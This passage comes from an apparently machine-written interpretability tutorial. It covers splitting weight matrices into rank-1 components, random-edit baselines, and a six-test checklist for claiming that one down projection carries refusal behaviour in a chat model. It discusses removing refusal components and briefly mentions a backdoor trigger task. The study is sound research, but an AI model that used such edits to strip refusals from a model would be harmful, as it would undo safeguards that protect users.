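[[1, 0], [0, 1]] = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] + [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

but it also equals

[[0.5, 0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] + [[0.5, −0.5], [−0.5, 0.5]]

A rank-2 matrix can be written as a sum of two rank-1 matrices in more than one way, and the effect of removing the first component depends on which division is used. Cao and colleagues choose between such divisions by linking each component to a feature in the model's activations.

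They then tested whether the components were meaningful. They gave a language model judge four texts on which a component was active and one text from another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On the Gemma matrix, the judge was right 62% of the time for their method and 20% of the time, no better than guessing, for an earlier method called VPD.

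The effect of an edit should also be compared with the effect of random edits. Suppose removing a component thought to carry refusal reduces refusals from 95% to 15%. If random rank-1 edits of the same size reduce them to 18% on average, the effect probably comes from general damage. If the random edits leave refusals at 94%, the component has a specific role.

Random directions can be too weak a baseline, however. In a matrix with thousands of dimensions, a random edit may act on a direction in which the inputs hardly vary and so do almost nothing, much as Wang and Veitch's formula did at randomly chosen heads. A stricter baseline is to remove other components that the same method found, matched for size and how often they are active. Measuring performance on unrelated tasks also helps, since an edit that makes the model write nonsense will also stop it from refusing.

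### A checklist for one down projection

Suppose a pretrained model with 32 blocks refuses 5 of 100 harmful requests, and ordinary fine-tuning turns it into a chat model that refuses 95. Starting again from the pretrained model, a researcher trains only the down projection of block 14. The resulting model also refuses 95, and the researcher claims that this down projection implements refusal in the chat model.

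The claim is too broad as it stands. A down projection W is linear, so it turns the hidden units h into Wh. If some direction d in its output separates harmful from harmless requests, then

d·(Wh) = (Wᵀd)·h

and the direction Wᵀd already separates them in the hidden units. The down projection therefore can't be what first makes harmful requests linearly distinguishable. It also can't write the refusal, which takes many tokens and many layers. At most, it could connect hidden units that respond to harm with a direction that makes later layers refuse. The tests below are for this narrower claim, and the numbers are only illustrations.

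| Test | Counts for the claim | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|
| Train each of the other 31 down projections in the pretrained model, with five seeds and tuned learning rates | Only block 14 reaches 95 refusals | Fifteen others reach it too |
| Give the one-matrix model 100 harmless requests with similar wording | It refuses 3 | It refuses 80 |
| Copy the chat model's matrix into the pretrained model | Refusals rise from 5 to 70 | They stay near 5 |
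| Put the pretrained matrix into the chat model | Refusals fall from 95 to 20 | They stay near 95 |
| In the chat model, replace what the matrix's change adds with its average over many requests | Refusals fall, or spread to harmless requests | The model still refuses only harmful requests |
| Remove the suspected part of the chat model's matrix, then matched random parts | Only the suspected part reduces refusals | Random parts reduce them as much |

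The first two tests show only what training can install. If training each of fifteen other matrices also produces 95 refusals, the researcher's result provides almost no evidence about block 14. If none does, block 14 may still only be the easiest place to change the behavior through training. The second test checks whether the researcher installed the right behavior, since a model that refuses almost everything could also refuse 95 of the harmful requests.

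The third and fourth tests, which concern the difference between the pretrained model and the chat model, can give conflicting results. If copying the matrix into the pretrained model raises refusals but taking it out of the chat model changes nothing, the chat model has another way to produce them. If copying it does nothing but taking it out stops the refusals, the matrix is necessary but depends on other changes. In that case, the researcher should also copy the gate and up projections, since they determine the down projection's input. If copying all three raises refusals, the claim should be about the whole MLP layer.

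Another useful test is to copy the matrix's output from the chat model into the pretrained model without changing its weights. If this restores refusal but copying the matrix's weights does not, the matrix is probably passing on a signal that arises earlier, like the heads in *Weight Patching*.

The fifth test checks most directly whether the matrix has to respond to the request. The average is the same vector for every input, so if the chat model still refuses only the harmful requests, other parts of the network must be distinguishing them, as frozen layers apparently did for the trigger in the backdoor task. The change to the down projection might still provide a useful constant signal, but it would not be the connection the researcher proposed.

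The researcher should set the thresholds before running the tests, as Jin and colleagues did for their prediction about adapter placement. Otherwise, a researcher who had hoped for 70 refusals could easily count a rise from 5 to 20 as a success. Passing all six tests would be strong evidence for the narrower claim about this chat model. That claim might not hold after further training, because Glass and colleagues found that refusal could return almost completely while the edit that had removed it stayed in place.
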